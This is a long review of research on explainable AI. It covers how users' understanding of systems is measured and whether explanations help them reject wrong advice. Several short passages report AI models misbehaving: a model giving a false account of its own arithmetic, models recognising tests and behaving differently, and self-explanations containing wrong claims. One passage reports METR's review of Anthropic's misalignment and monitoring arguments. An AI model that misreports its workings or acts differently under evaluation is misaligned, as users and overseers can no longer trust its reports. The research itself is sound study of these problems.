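These experiments used image and text classifiers far simpler than today's assistants. An assistant can also produce a misleading explanation of itself without anyone designing it to, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described adding numbers by the method taught in school, which it had not used. A user who checks such an explanation against what they know of arithmetic will find no mistakes, but will have validated the school method instead of the one the model used.

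When users test a model with chosen inputs, it may recognise the test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this among its limitations, stating that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The problem matters most when users are checking for faults that a model might conceal, and much less when they are checking simple arithmetic.

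Specialists have trouble validating these models too. Anthropic argued in its risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read the company's internal version, and examples missing from the public one lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

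For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up its research, but researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public cannot fully check either judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration of research.

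An end user usually has a narrower question than METR's, such as whether an assistant can do their bookkeeping. But the results of a test on last year's accounts apply only to the version tested. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which an update made an AI more accurate but reduced the performance of people working with it, because the update introduced errors in cases where they had learned to trust the AI. The user would therefore benefit from keeping the test accounts and rerunning them after each update, adding any new kinds of transaction the business has taken on since.

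## How system understanding is measured and which explanations increase it

Researchers have to test users to measure how well they understand a system, because the system's own results show only how well it does its task. A bookkeeping assistant's results on last year's accounts, for example, don't measure its user's understanding. The table shows the five main ways to test users, applied to the insulin adviser with the rules of the first experiment.

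| Measure | Question for the user | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | "It is 29 °C, you are cheerful and you plan to drink two coffees. What will the adviser recommend?" | A lucky guess, or a right answer for the wrong reason |
| Naming the decisive factor | "Which of these three factors decides the advice?" | Ignorance of the threshold, and of whether the factor raises or lowers the dose |
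| Altering the output | "What is the smallest change that would remove the reason for a higher dose?" | Ignorance of every rule except the one in question |
| Explaining the system | "How does the adviser work?" | Phrases that the user has memorised but cannot apply |
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand the adviser, from 1 to 7?" | Any mistake the user is unaware of |

Researchers call prediction "forward simulation", because the user works forward from the inputs to the output. The result depends on whether the explanation is on the screen during the test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations while they learned to predict a system's classifications but not during the test, so they had to rely on memory. A test with the explanation in view measures how well people can read and apply it. A patient may need both skills, because they may have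 the adviser's rules on a leaflet at home but not in a restaurant.

Altering a system's output is harder than predicting it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people both tasks, and they did worse when they had to reason backwards from the result they wanted. In a preparatory study, the researchers had told participants to "select one attribute and change it as little as possible". Without "as little as possible", someone could alter the output by pushing a slider to the end, with no idea where the threshold is.

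Asking users to explain a system in their own words gives researchers the most information, but someone has to judge the answers, and fluent speakers have an advantage. Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative about what a user can do.

Studies are hard to compare because researchers do not agree on what to measure. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Stumpf complained in her talk that many studies of explanations never involve people. Timo Speith described a review of 160 publications that found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI. He wanted researchers to be clearer about whether they are measuring a person's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model.

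Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, then comparing the two. They also recommend asking how confident people are in each answer, and analysing the questions individually rather than only counting correct answers, because two people with the same total may have misunderstood different parts of the system.

### Allowing for guesswork

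People who guess are sometimes right, so a raw score exaggerates what they know. A common correction is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

where "chance" is the share of right answers expected from guessing. The result is 0 for someone who does no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect score. In the first insulin experiment, participants chose the decisive factor from three, so chance was 33 per cent. Those without explanations scored nearly 70 per cent, which the formula reduces to about 0.55. When there are only two possible answers, as in predicting a higher or lower dose, chance is 50 per cent and a score of 70 per cent becomes 0.4.

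The formula assumes that people who do not know the answer choose evenly among the options. If the adviser recommended a higher dose in 21 of 30 test situations, someone who always answered "higher" would score 70 per cent, or 0.4 after the correction, without learning any of the adviser's rules. The formula also does not correct for common sense. Someone who has never seen the adviser might well guess that illness matters more than mood. Researchers therefore need a control group that uses the same system without explanations to see what the explanations added.

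### The first insulin experiment

Van der Waa and colleagues included such a group and used three of the five measures. They divided 45 adults, aged 18 to 64, into three equal groups. In a learning phase, everyone saw 18 situations with the adviser's recommendation and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group also received a rule-based explanation of each recommendation, another received an example-based one, and the third received none. The researchers did not tell participants what the learning phase was for or ask them to concentrate on the explanations.

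The test consisted of 30 new situations without advice or explanations. For each, participants predicted what the adviser would recommend and then picked the factor they thought had determined it. Afterwards, they rated their own understanding on eight seven-point questionnaire items.

People who received rules were significantly better at naming the decisive factor than people who received examples or no explanation, and the type of explanation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in scores. Examples made no significant difference to these scores. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice, but people who received rules still rated their understanding significantly higher than people who received no explanation.

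These ratings were a poor guide to who had understood the adviser. Self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007) and a weak correlation with naming the decisive factor (0.192). With so few participants, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.46, so a moderate link is possible. But anyone relying on the ratings alone would have concluded that the rules improved understanding in general, when participants had improved on only one of the two tests.

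Van der Waa and colleagues offer two reasons why predictions did not improve. One is that the situations may have been too intuitive. This is only a partial answer, because rules did help participants name the factor. It would account for the result if predicting the advice was even easier than naming the factor. The other reason is that the explanations were hard to apply to new situations, as most participants who had received them said in conversations after the experiment. Several also wanted to know why a rule held. The researchers conclude that explanations should describe causes as well as the link between input and output. They did not test any such explanation, and a patient could not work out that the adviser's threshold is 26 °C just from knowing why heat changes the need for insulin.

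The small group sizes may also explain this result. With 15 people per group, a standard comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is a lot for a few sentences of explanation. Detecting half that difference would take about 64 people per group. Several participants also did not understand what it meant when a factor was highlighted on the screen.

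### Explaining a system in one's own words

Because right and wrong answers reveal little about how people reach them, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about Austria's AMS algorithm for *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Each participant followed a flowchart of how the algorithm scored Hannah, a fictional job-seeker. It began with recording her personal details and ended with the employee confirming her group. Ten people read the accompanying information as text, ten heard it from a researcher they could interrupt with questions, and ten opened it by clicking buttons on a web page.

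Participants then estimated three other job-seekers' chances of finding work and judged whether the algorithm had treated them fairly. They also explained how it would handle a fourth person, a woman with caring duties, and why it ranked a similar man without such duties higher.

To analyse the answers, Schmude and colleagues borrowed a framework from the education researchers Wiggins and McTighe, who describe six facets of understanding:

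- **Explain:** give a general account of the subject and make connections.
- **Interpret:** make it meaningful, for example through an analogy or an anecdote.
- **Apply:** use it in different circumstances.
- **Take perspective:** see the larger picture and consider it critically.
- **Empathise:** perceive what others feel and value, even if it seems odd.
- **Self-reflect:** recognise the beliefs and habits that shape one's own understanding.

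No participant showed all six, but several combined up to four in a single answer. People looking for work tended to empathise with the job-seekers, while those who had never dealt with the employment service more often took a critical perspective. Some people forgot what they had learned because they could not look back at the flowchart during the tasks. One car mechanic began to describe how the algorithm used the data, then gave up, saying "I don't know how to explain it".

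The framework captures understanding that a prediction test would miss, such as seeing what a score means for someone's life. It is less suited to establishing whether a person knows how the algorithm behaves. One participant disagreed with a low score, arguing that caterers were short of staff and would overlook the applicant's age. Schmude and colleagues found three facets of understanding in this answer, but it shows knowledge of the labour market more than of the algorithm. They acknowledge that their analysis sometimes did not clearly separate the two.

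Participants who read text had more difficulty understanding the algorithm than the others. Those who talked with the researcher interpreted, empathised and reflected more. The conversation may have caused this, but they also spoke more words, which gave them more opportunities to show these facets of understanding. Six of the ten people in the dialogue group were job-seekers or worked in employment services, compared with one of the ten who read text. Job-seekers tended to empathise more anyway, so the interviews cannot show how much of the difference came from the format.

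### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion among people using local explanations of an AI system.

Their participants imagined lending money through an online platform. A model estimated the risk that each borrower would miss a payment, and the platform explained each estimate with Shapley values. This method, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the features that contributed to it, so that

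estimated risk = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇,

where each φ is the contribution of one of the seven features the model used. The base value was 32 per cent, the share of loans in the data that had gone wrong. For one borrower, having three or more dependants reduced the estimate by 7 percentage points. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table, with red shading for features that raised the risk and blue for those that lowered it. They could also call up new requests or invent one and see the model's estimate.

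Forty people took part with a moderator present, and another 107 took part online without one. They explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its estimates, and then saw how they had done. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates without explanations | Not part of this study | 4.33 |
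| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the moderated group, 63 per cent lowered their rating between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, as did 72 per cent of the online group. The moderated group had answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, when guessing would have produced 1.86. Corrected for chance, these scores are only about 0.16 and 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

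Writing an explanation made many of the moderated participants doubt their understanding, but the online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. The online participants had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group, and their predictions were further from the model's. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021), a thesis that includes this work, describes them as relying on quick, intuitive thinking. They understood less than the moderated group but rated their understanding higher. Researchers who recruit participants online and only ask them how well they understood may therefore overestimate their understanding.

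Part of the final drop may be due to the difficulty of the test. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, but six of the eight questions asked participants to place a borrower in one of five risk bands. Someone could accurately choose 4 and still pick the wrong band. On average, participants' answers were only a little over one band away from the model's, so they had either learned something about the model or guessed sensibly. The drop after writing is better evidence of an illusion, because Chromik and colleagues had not yet shown participants their results.

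The experiment does not establish whether the explanations improved people's predictions, because everyone who took the test had already seen explanations. Online participants' ratings rose after they explored the explanations, but by then they had also spent more time with the system.

### Why local explanations may not add up

The participants in both experiments received explanations of single cases and had to work out the system's general behaviour themselves. One obstacle is that features interact. Suppose a program estimates a risk of 70 per cent for self-employed people who live in the countryside and 30 per cent for everyone else. When someone who is both is compared with someone who is neither, Shapley values divide the 40-point difference equally, with 20 points for self-employment and 20 for living in the countryside. This is correct by the method's rules, but a user who concludes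 that self-employment adds 20 points in a city will be wrong, because there it adds nothing.

Another obstacle is the number of possible cases. The seven features in the lending experiment had between two and four values each, which makes 384 combinations. A table of 16 requests covers at most 4 per cent of them. Users have to decide which patterns they see will hold in other cases, and they can't learn this from a local explanation.

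Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they looked for rules that always applied. When they found exceptions, they did not know whether to generalise from them. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that a feature always pushed the risk in one direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. To remember what they had seen, they made up short summaries, such as one about self-employed people in rural areas, but these left out other features that had affected the result.

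A global explanation describes a system's general pattern of behavior, so users do not have to work it out themselves. Stumpf and colleagues recommend global explanations for checking whether a whole system is fair or safe, but note that a local explanation can still reveal that something is wrong. For example, if a local explanation shows that one refusal depended on the applicant's gender, an auditor knows to check whether gender affects other decisions. However, a global explanation, like a surrogate decision tree, may leave out the exceptions that a user most needs to know about.

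Interaction is another way to fill the gaps. Chromik argues in the thesis that one fixed explanation is unlikely to answer all of a user's questions, and therefore explores systems that allow follow-up questions and ask users what they expect before showing them the prediction. According to the summary by Chromik and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that people understood an algorithm better with an interactive interface, both by their own account and in tests. But the lending platform was also interactive, and its users still predicted poorly. Trying out cases helps only if people try informative ones, and the online participants gave themselves little time to do so.

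Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, tested explanations that took users' input into account. Players of an online game chose plants to feed to an alien, whose health depended on the combination. They could not rely on prior knowledge, as they might have in a task about insulin. Some players received counterfactual explanations, and a control group received none. The researchers compared two methods of generating the explanations, both of which let players influence what they were shown. Players who used the method designed around their feedback performed better and understood better.

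This supports a particular method more than interaction in general, because players using the rival method could also give input. Suffian and colleagues analysed results from only 70 of their 101 participants, including 24 in the control group. If people who found the game confusing were more likely to drop out, the remaining players would not be typical of users.

### Rules, weights and counterfactuals

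Researchers have long compared styles of explanation without finding one that is always best. Lim, Dey and Avrahami reported in 2009 that rules helped people understand how a system behaved. According to van der Waa and colleagues, rules explaining why a system did something helped more than rules explaining why it did not do something else. Later studies had conflicting results on whether rules or feature weights helped more, and Lim returned to the question in 2026 with Bin Rawshan and Wang.

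Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave people global explanations of two neural networks, one that judged wine quality and one that judged whether mushrooms were edible. Some participants saw weights, which they could multiply by an item's measurements and add up. Others saw a decision tree, which branched on whether a measurement was above or below a threshold, and others saw a combination of weights and a tree. In a preparatory study, the researchers replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowledge of mushrooms would not help participants.

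Weights were most helpful for wine and rules for mushrooms, which fits the structure of the two problems. In the wine data, more of a substance tended to push the result steadily in one direction, which a weight describes well. The mushroom data had more abrupt and irregular patterns, which suit a tree. People's predictions were also significantly worse when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, a problem they did not have with weights. So a designer who wants users to remember how a system behaves might choose weights even where a tree describes it better, and put the tree in a manual.

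People also used the same explanation in different ways. The researchers identified seven strategies from preparatory interviews with 24 students. Given weights, some students did approximate sums, while others looked for the features that mattered most. An analysis based on a computer model of their reasoning suggests that the sums worked less well when the numbers were large. When people had to alter an output, relying on whatever came to mind most easily was the least effective strategy. An experiment that reports only average scores for "weights" combines the results of people using different strategies.

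According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people consistently feel that they understand a system better after receiving counterfactual explanations, but several studies have found no improvement in tests of their understanding. The paper compares point counterfactuals, which give a single alternative ("At 22 °C, the adviser would have had no reason to recommend a higher dose"), with interval counterfactuals, which give a range ("At any temperature up to 26 °C, it would have had no reason to"). In a controlled study, people who received interval counterfactuals understood the model significantly better than people who received no explanation. Point counterfactuals had no significant effect, although the study may have missed a small one.

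The advantage of intervals is plausible because people can see the boundary in a range but have to guess it from a single point. An interval resembles a rule in this respect, so the result suggests that an explanation's content may matter more than whether researchers classify it as a rule or a counterfactual.

Participants' comments are a weak basis for choosing between explanation styles. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants described rules as useful and easy to understand, 11 found examples easy and quick, eight found feature-based explanations helpful and clear, and only six praised counterfactuals. Participants given counterfactuals also understood the explanations less well than those given feature-based ones. These results show how people rated and understood the explanations, but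 not who could have predicted the system's next decision, a distinction Speith wanted researchers to draw.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

Researchers test a language model's explanations of its own answers by checking whether they help people predict its answers to other questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, explaining that "all aquatic animals swim". A user would then expect it to say yes about starfish too. If it says no, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the model's answer about dolphins was correct.

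The usual procedure has two phases, set out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). A predictor *P*, who may be a person or another model, first sees the original question *x*, the model's answer *y* and a changed question *x*′, and predicts the new answer. The predictor then tries again with the explanation *e*:

first prediction = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

second prediction = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

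The gain in accuracy from the first prediction to the second measures how much the explanation helped. Researchers call this task counterfactual simulation, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues use that term for a different task, changing an input to get another output.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used this procedure with yes-or-no questions. They told human participants to predict what a "robot" would answer, regardless of what the participants believed to be true. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Explanations improved the predictions of both people and AI judges. The weaker of the two AI judges gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, since it already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Explanations helped about as much whether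 the explained model had reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

The size of the gain also depended on how Hong and Roth changed the question. When they added background facts, the stronger judge could predict many answers without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. The AI judges could also withhold an answer if they judged the information insufficient, so some of their gain may have come from answering more often. The human participants saw explanations from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

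*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. Five AI models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the behaviour of two others, and the two models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. This was because the explanations contained specific statements about what would change the model's behaviour, and many of these were wrong.

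The two studies may disagree because they used different cases. Hong and Roth asked ordinary factual questions, where an explanation can reveal the model's assumptions, such as those about cheetahs. *Would this change your answer?* concerns mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended tasks. Users most need to understand a model in these cases, but its own explanations seem to be least reliable there. Only AI models made the predictions in that study, so people might do better or worse with the same explanations.

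Understanding is harder to test when a system's answers are open-ended. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, but an explanation may help a reader predict that it will mention the opening ceremony. Users can also test their own predictions informally. For example, if an assistant has explained why a medicine is safe to take with grapefruit, a user can use the explanation to predict its answer about a second medicine, and then ask. A wrong prediction means that either the explanation or the user's reading of it was mistaken. Even if the prediction is right, the user has learned only how the assistant handles one more question, not whether its medical advice is correct.

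## Whether understanding a system leads people to question its advice

A user who correctly predicts what an assistant will say about a second medicine still has to decide whether to act on the answer. Critical questioning means examining the reasons for advice before accepting or rejecting it. A patient whose adviser recommends more insulin on a hot day might ask which factor led to the recommendation and whether heat affects their own need for insulin, and may well then follow the advice.

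General distrust does not depend on the case in this way. Suppose another patient dislikes computers and does the opposite of every third recommendation, whatever it is. If the adviser has two possible recommendations and is right two times in three, this habit lowers the patient's share of correct decisions from 67 to 56 per cent, because the patient rejects more right advice than wrong advice.

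Researchers rarely observe directly whether people question a system's advice. They usually record only whether people followed it, and infer questioning when people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. This inference can fail because someone who carefully examines a wrong recommendation but accepts it for a plausible, mistaken reason looks the same in the data as someone who accepts it without thinking.

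### The argument from understanding to better decisions

Many researchers expect explanations to improve decisions by improving users' understanding. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation gives the user information about how the system arrives at its advice.
2. This information helps the user understand the system.
3. A user who understands the system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
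4. The user rejects its advice in those cases and accepts it in others.
5. As a result, the user makes better decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed a similar chain of effects before running their insulin experiments. They expected understanding to improve decisions and the persuasive power of explanations to worsen them, since a persuasive explanation can convince people to follow wrong advice.

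Explanations only sometimes improve understanding, as the first insulin experiment showed. Understanding a system also may not help people recognize its errors, because a patient who knows the faulty adviser's thresholds may not know that they are wrong. And an explanation can change what people do without changing their understanding of the system.

### The second insulin experiment

For their second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues recruited 45 new participants and used the faulty adviser, which was right two times in three. After the 18 practice situations with feedback, participants faced 30 new situations, each with the adviser's recommendation. Two of the three groups also saw a rule-based or example-based explanation. The researchers measured persuasive power by counting how often participants followed the advice. They also counted how often participants chose the correct dose.

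Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than people who received none (p = .049 for rules, p < .001 for examples). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect, and researchers conventionally require it to be below .05. The result for rules barely meets this standard, and only if the analysis leaves out one participant who saw rules but followed only a third of the advice. The result for examples is much stronger. The researchers had expected examples to persuade people, because the examples described occasions when the adviser was right, but they had expected rules to have little effect.

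Decisions were slightly better with explanations, but not significantly so (p = .192), and persuasion alone could have caused the difference. Suppose ten of the 30 recommendations are wrong, and an explanation leads someone to accept six more recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. On average, four of the six will be right and two wrong, so the person makes two more correct decisions overall. Accepting more advice in this way raises accuracy on average whenever the adviser is right more than half the time. A small rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people have learned to tell good advice from bad.

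Participants also rated how well they could tell when the advice was correct. The correlation between these ratings and the number of correct decisions was weak (0.146) and not significant.

The experiment did not measure understanding, so it cannot show how understanding affects decisions. The researchers kept the two tests separate because one could have taught participants something that helped them in the other, and they acknowledge that this limits their conclusions. Perhaps the few participants who worked out the faulty thresholds did reject the recommendations they should have. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in decisions.

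### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

A larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested both abilities in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether participants could see the model's formula and whether the model used two features or eight. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

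In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

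To see whether people would correct a serious mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. Participants who could see a formula corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, produced the same result.

Seeing the formula seems to have made people worse at correcting the model, whether or not they understood it. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were particularly bad at predicting the model, but the number of features made little difference to how well people corrected it. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and in the fourth when a message pointed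 out the odd layout.

Correctly predicting the model's output may also have made participants' own estimates worse. In the first two experiments, their predictions stayed on the screen while they estimated the price themselves, so anyone who had correctly predicted a price that was far too high still had that number in view. People with a black-box model tended to predict a lower price because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistake may have made their own estimates more accurate.

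In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave initial estimates closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen that prediction. They had apparently begun to price apartments the way the model did. Users who adopt a system's method may lose some of the independent judgement they need to check the system.

Someone looking for a fault could still find it in the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to study the formula and a reason to look for weaknesses, while the participants were only trying to price a series of apartments.

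Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, also tested prediction and reliance in the same people. Their 274 participants identified the species of bird in each of 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the photographs. One group saw feature-based explanations, which highlighted parts of the photograph, and another saw example-based explanations, which showed two similar images from the training data. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw only the suggestion.

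| Explanation | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Afterwards, participants used the explanations to predict what the AI would call the birds in four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and both example images showed the species it had suggested, people who saw examples were about 34 percentage points better at predicting its answer than people who saw only highlighted features. Yet the examples also made the AI's mistakes more convincing. In the main task, the groups that saw examples were more likely than the group without explanations to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

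The prediction test was easy, though. Participants could name the species the AI had chosen by looking at the examples, without knowing why it had chosen it, a weakness that Casolin and colleagues acknowledge. The results show that being able to predict the AI's answer in this way does not protect people from bad advice, but they don't show whether knowing its reasons would.

Decisions can also improve when people find an explanation harder to understand. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Those who received counterfactual explanations rated them less understandable but made more accurate decisions overall, partly because they relied on the AI more when it was right.

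### Explanations and confidence scores

Much of the early evidence that explanations improve decisions came from tasks where the AI was better than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, people working alone detected fake reviews with 51 per cent accuracy, the AI with 87 per cent, and people using the AI's advice and explanations with 75 per cent. In such tasks, people can improve simply by deferring to the AI more often, and they would do better still by leaving the task to it.

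The researchers therefore tested 1,626 people on tasks where the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82 per cent accurate and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score were 89 per cent accurate. Also highlighting the words behind the verdict made no significant difference (88 per cent). Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Replacing the AI's highlights with passages selected by a person did not significantly improve accuracy.

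The confidence score helped participants locate the AI's errors. The AI was wrong about eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those errors were in the half where it was less confident. Participants could use the score to decide which verdicts to examine without knowing anything else about the system, so users do not always need to understand a system to know when it may be wrong. But a score's usefulness depends on its calibration, meaning how closely it matches the real chance of being right, and the researchers had to correct the model's raw scores before using them.

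Bansal and colleagues explained individual recommendations and did not test how well people understood the AI. Their results are strong evidence against assuming that such explanations lead people to reject advice selectively, but they provide little evidence about users who know a system well.

### When advice is cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the explanation and accept the advice. For example, in a reading comprehension task, checking a written justification can take as much effort as answering the question unaided. They think this is why earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

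In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations didn't affect how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers when the maze was easy, but they reduced this over-reliance when the maze was hard. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow or that came with harder tasks.

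These results show that explanations can lead people to catch mistakes, but not that people catch them because they understand the system. Someone can trace an AI's route through a maze, or open a source an assistant has cited, and check the answer without learning how the system produced it. An insulin recommendation is harder to check this way, because the explanation alone doesn't show whether the dose is right. Casolin and colleagues also object that this research considered only over-reliance. People who accept fewer wrong answers may also be rejecting more right ones.

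Explaining the subject behind a system's advice may make the advice more convincing without making it easier to check. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, Feustel, Schindler and colleagues let 80 people question a program about an AI's decisions on loans and diabetes risk. For half of the participants, the AI had been trained on reversed answers, so it was systematically wrong. The researchers expected background knowledge, such as why lenders care about savings, to help people notice the errors. Instead, in the loan task, people who asked for this knowledge agreed with the wrong AI more, rating their agreement at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for those who did not ask.

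That comparison is between 13 conversations and 27, and participants chose whether to ask, so those already inclined to agree may have asked more often. The evidence is stronger for a difference in what participants asked about. They requested a counterfactual, which shows what would change the AI's decision, in 71 per cent of conversations where background knowledge about lending or diabetes was unavailable, but in only 36 per cent where it was available.

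### When questioning pays

Even selective rejection does not always improve decisions. Suppose a system with two possible recommendations is right in a share *a* of cases. Its user rejects a share *w* of the wrong recommendations and a share *c* of the correct ones. The user's final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

The first part counts correct advice that the user accepts. The second counts wrong advice that the user rejects, which leads to the right answer because there is only one alternative. Someone who accepts everything has an accuracy of *a*, so questioning helps only if

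(1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*.

To benefit from questioning advice, the user has to correct more mistakes than they introduce. A patient who rejects five of the faulty insulin adviser's ten wrong recommendations and five of its 20 correct ones gains nothing. The table shows how the limit changes for someone who catches half of a system's errors (*w* = 0.5).

| System accuracy (*a*) | Share of correct advice the user can reject before questioning stops helping (*c*) |
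|---|---|
| 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The participants who judged beer reviews with the help of the AI and its confidence score were 89 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone. If they caught half of the AI's errors, they rejected only about 3.6 per cent of its correct verdicts. That is impressively selective, but they could also do this task well by themselves.

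The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. If an assistant correctly says that two medicines are safe to take together, doubting it may lead only to an unnecessary call to the pharmacist, while accepting the same advice when it is wrong could put the user in hospital. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. A user who catches half the errors of a system that is right 90 per cent of the time could then reject up to 56 per cent of its correct advice and still suffer less harm than by accepting everything. When there are many possible answers, however, users have to be more selective about what they question, because they may replace one wrong answer with another, as a bird-watcher might when identifying a species.

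A single accuracy figure also does not show where the errors occur. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and eight of the ten errors fall in ten cases of a recognisable kind. A user who rejects the advice in those ten cases and accepts the rest will be right 96 times. The user only needs to know the kind of case in which the system fails, and does not have to judge individual recommendations. This is the strongest reason to expect system understanding to improve decisions, but it applies only if the errors form a pattern that the user can learn.

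### Systems that are more accurate than their users

The limits in the table become stricter as systems improve, and experimental results fit this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary.

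People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so this finding does not show that AI makes people's decisions worse. The negative figure means that, on average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone may be the relevant one.

The average also combines two opposite results. The combination of person and AI outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

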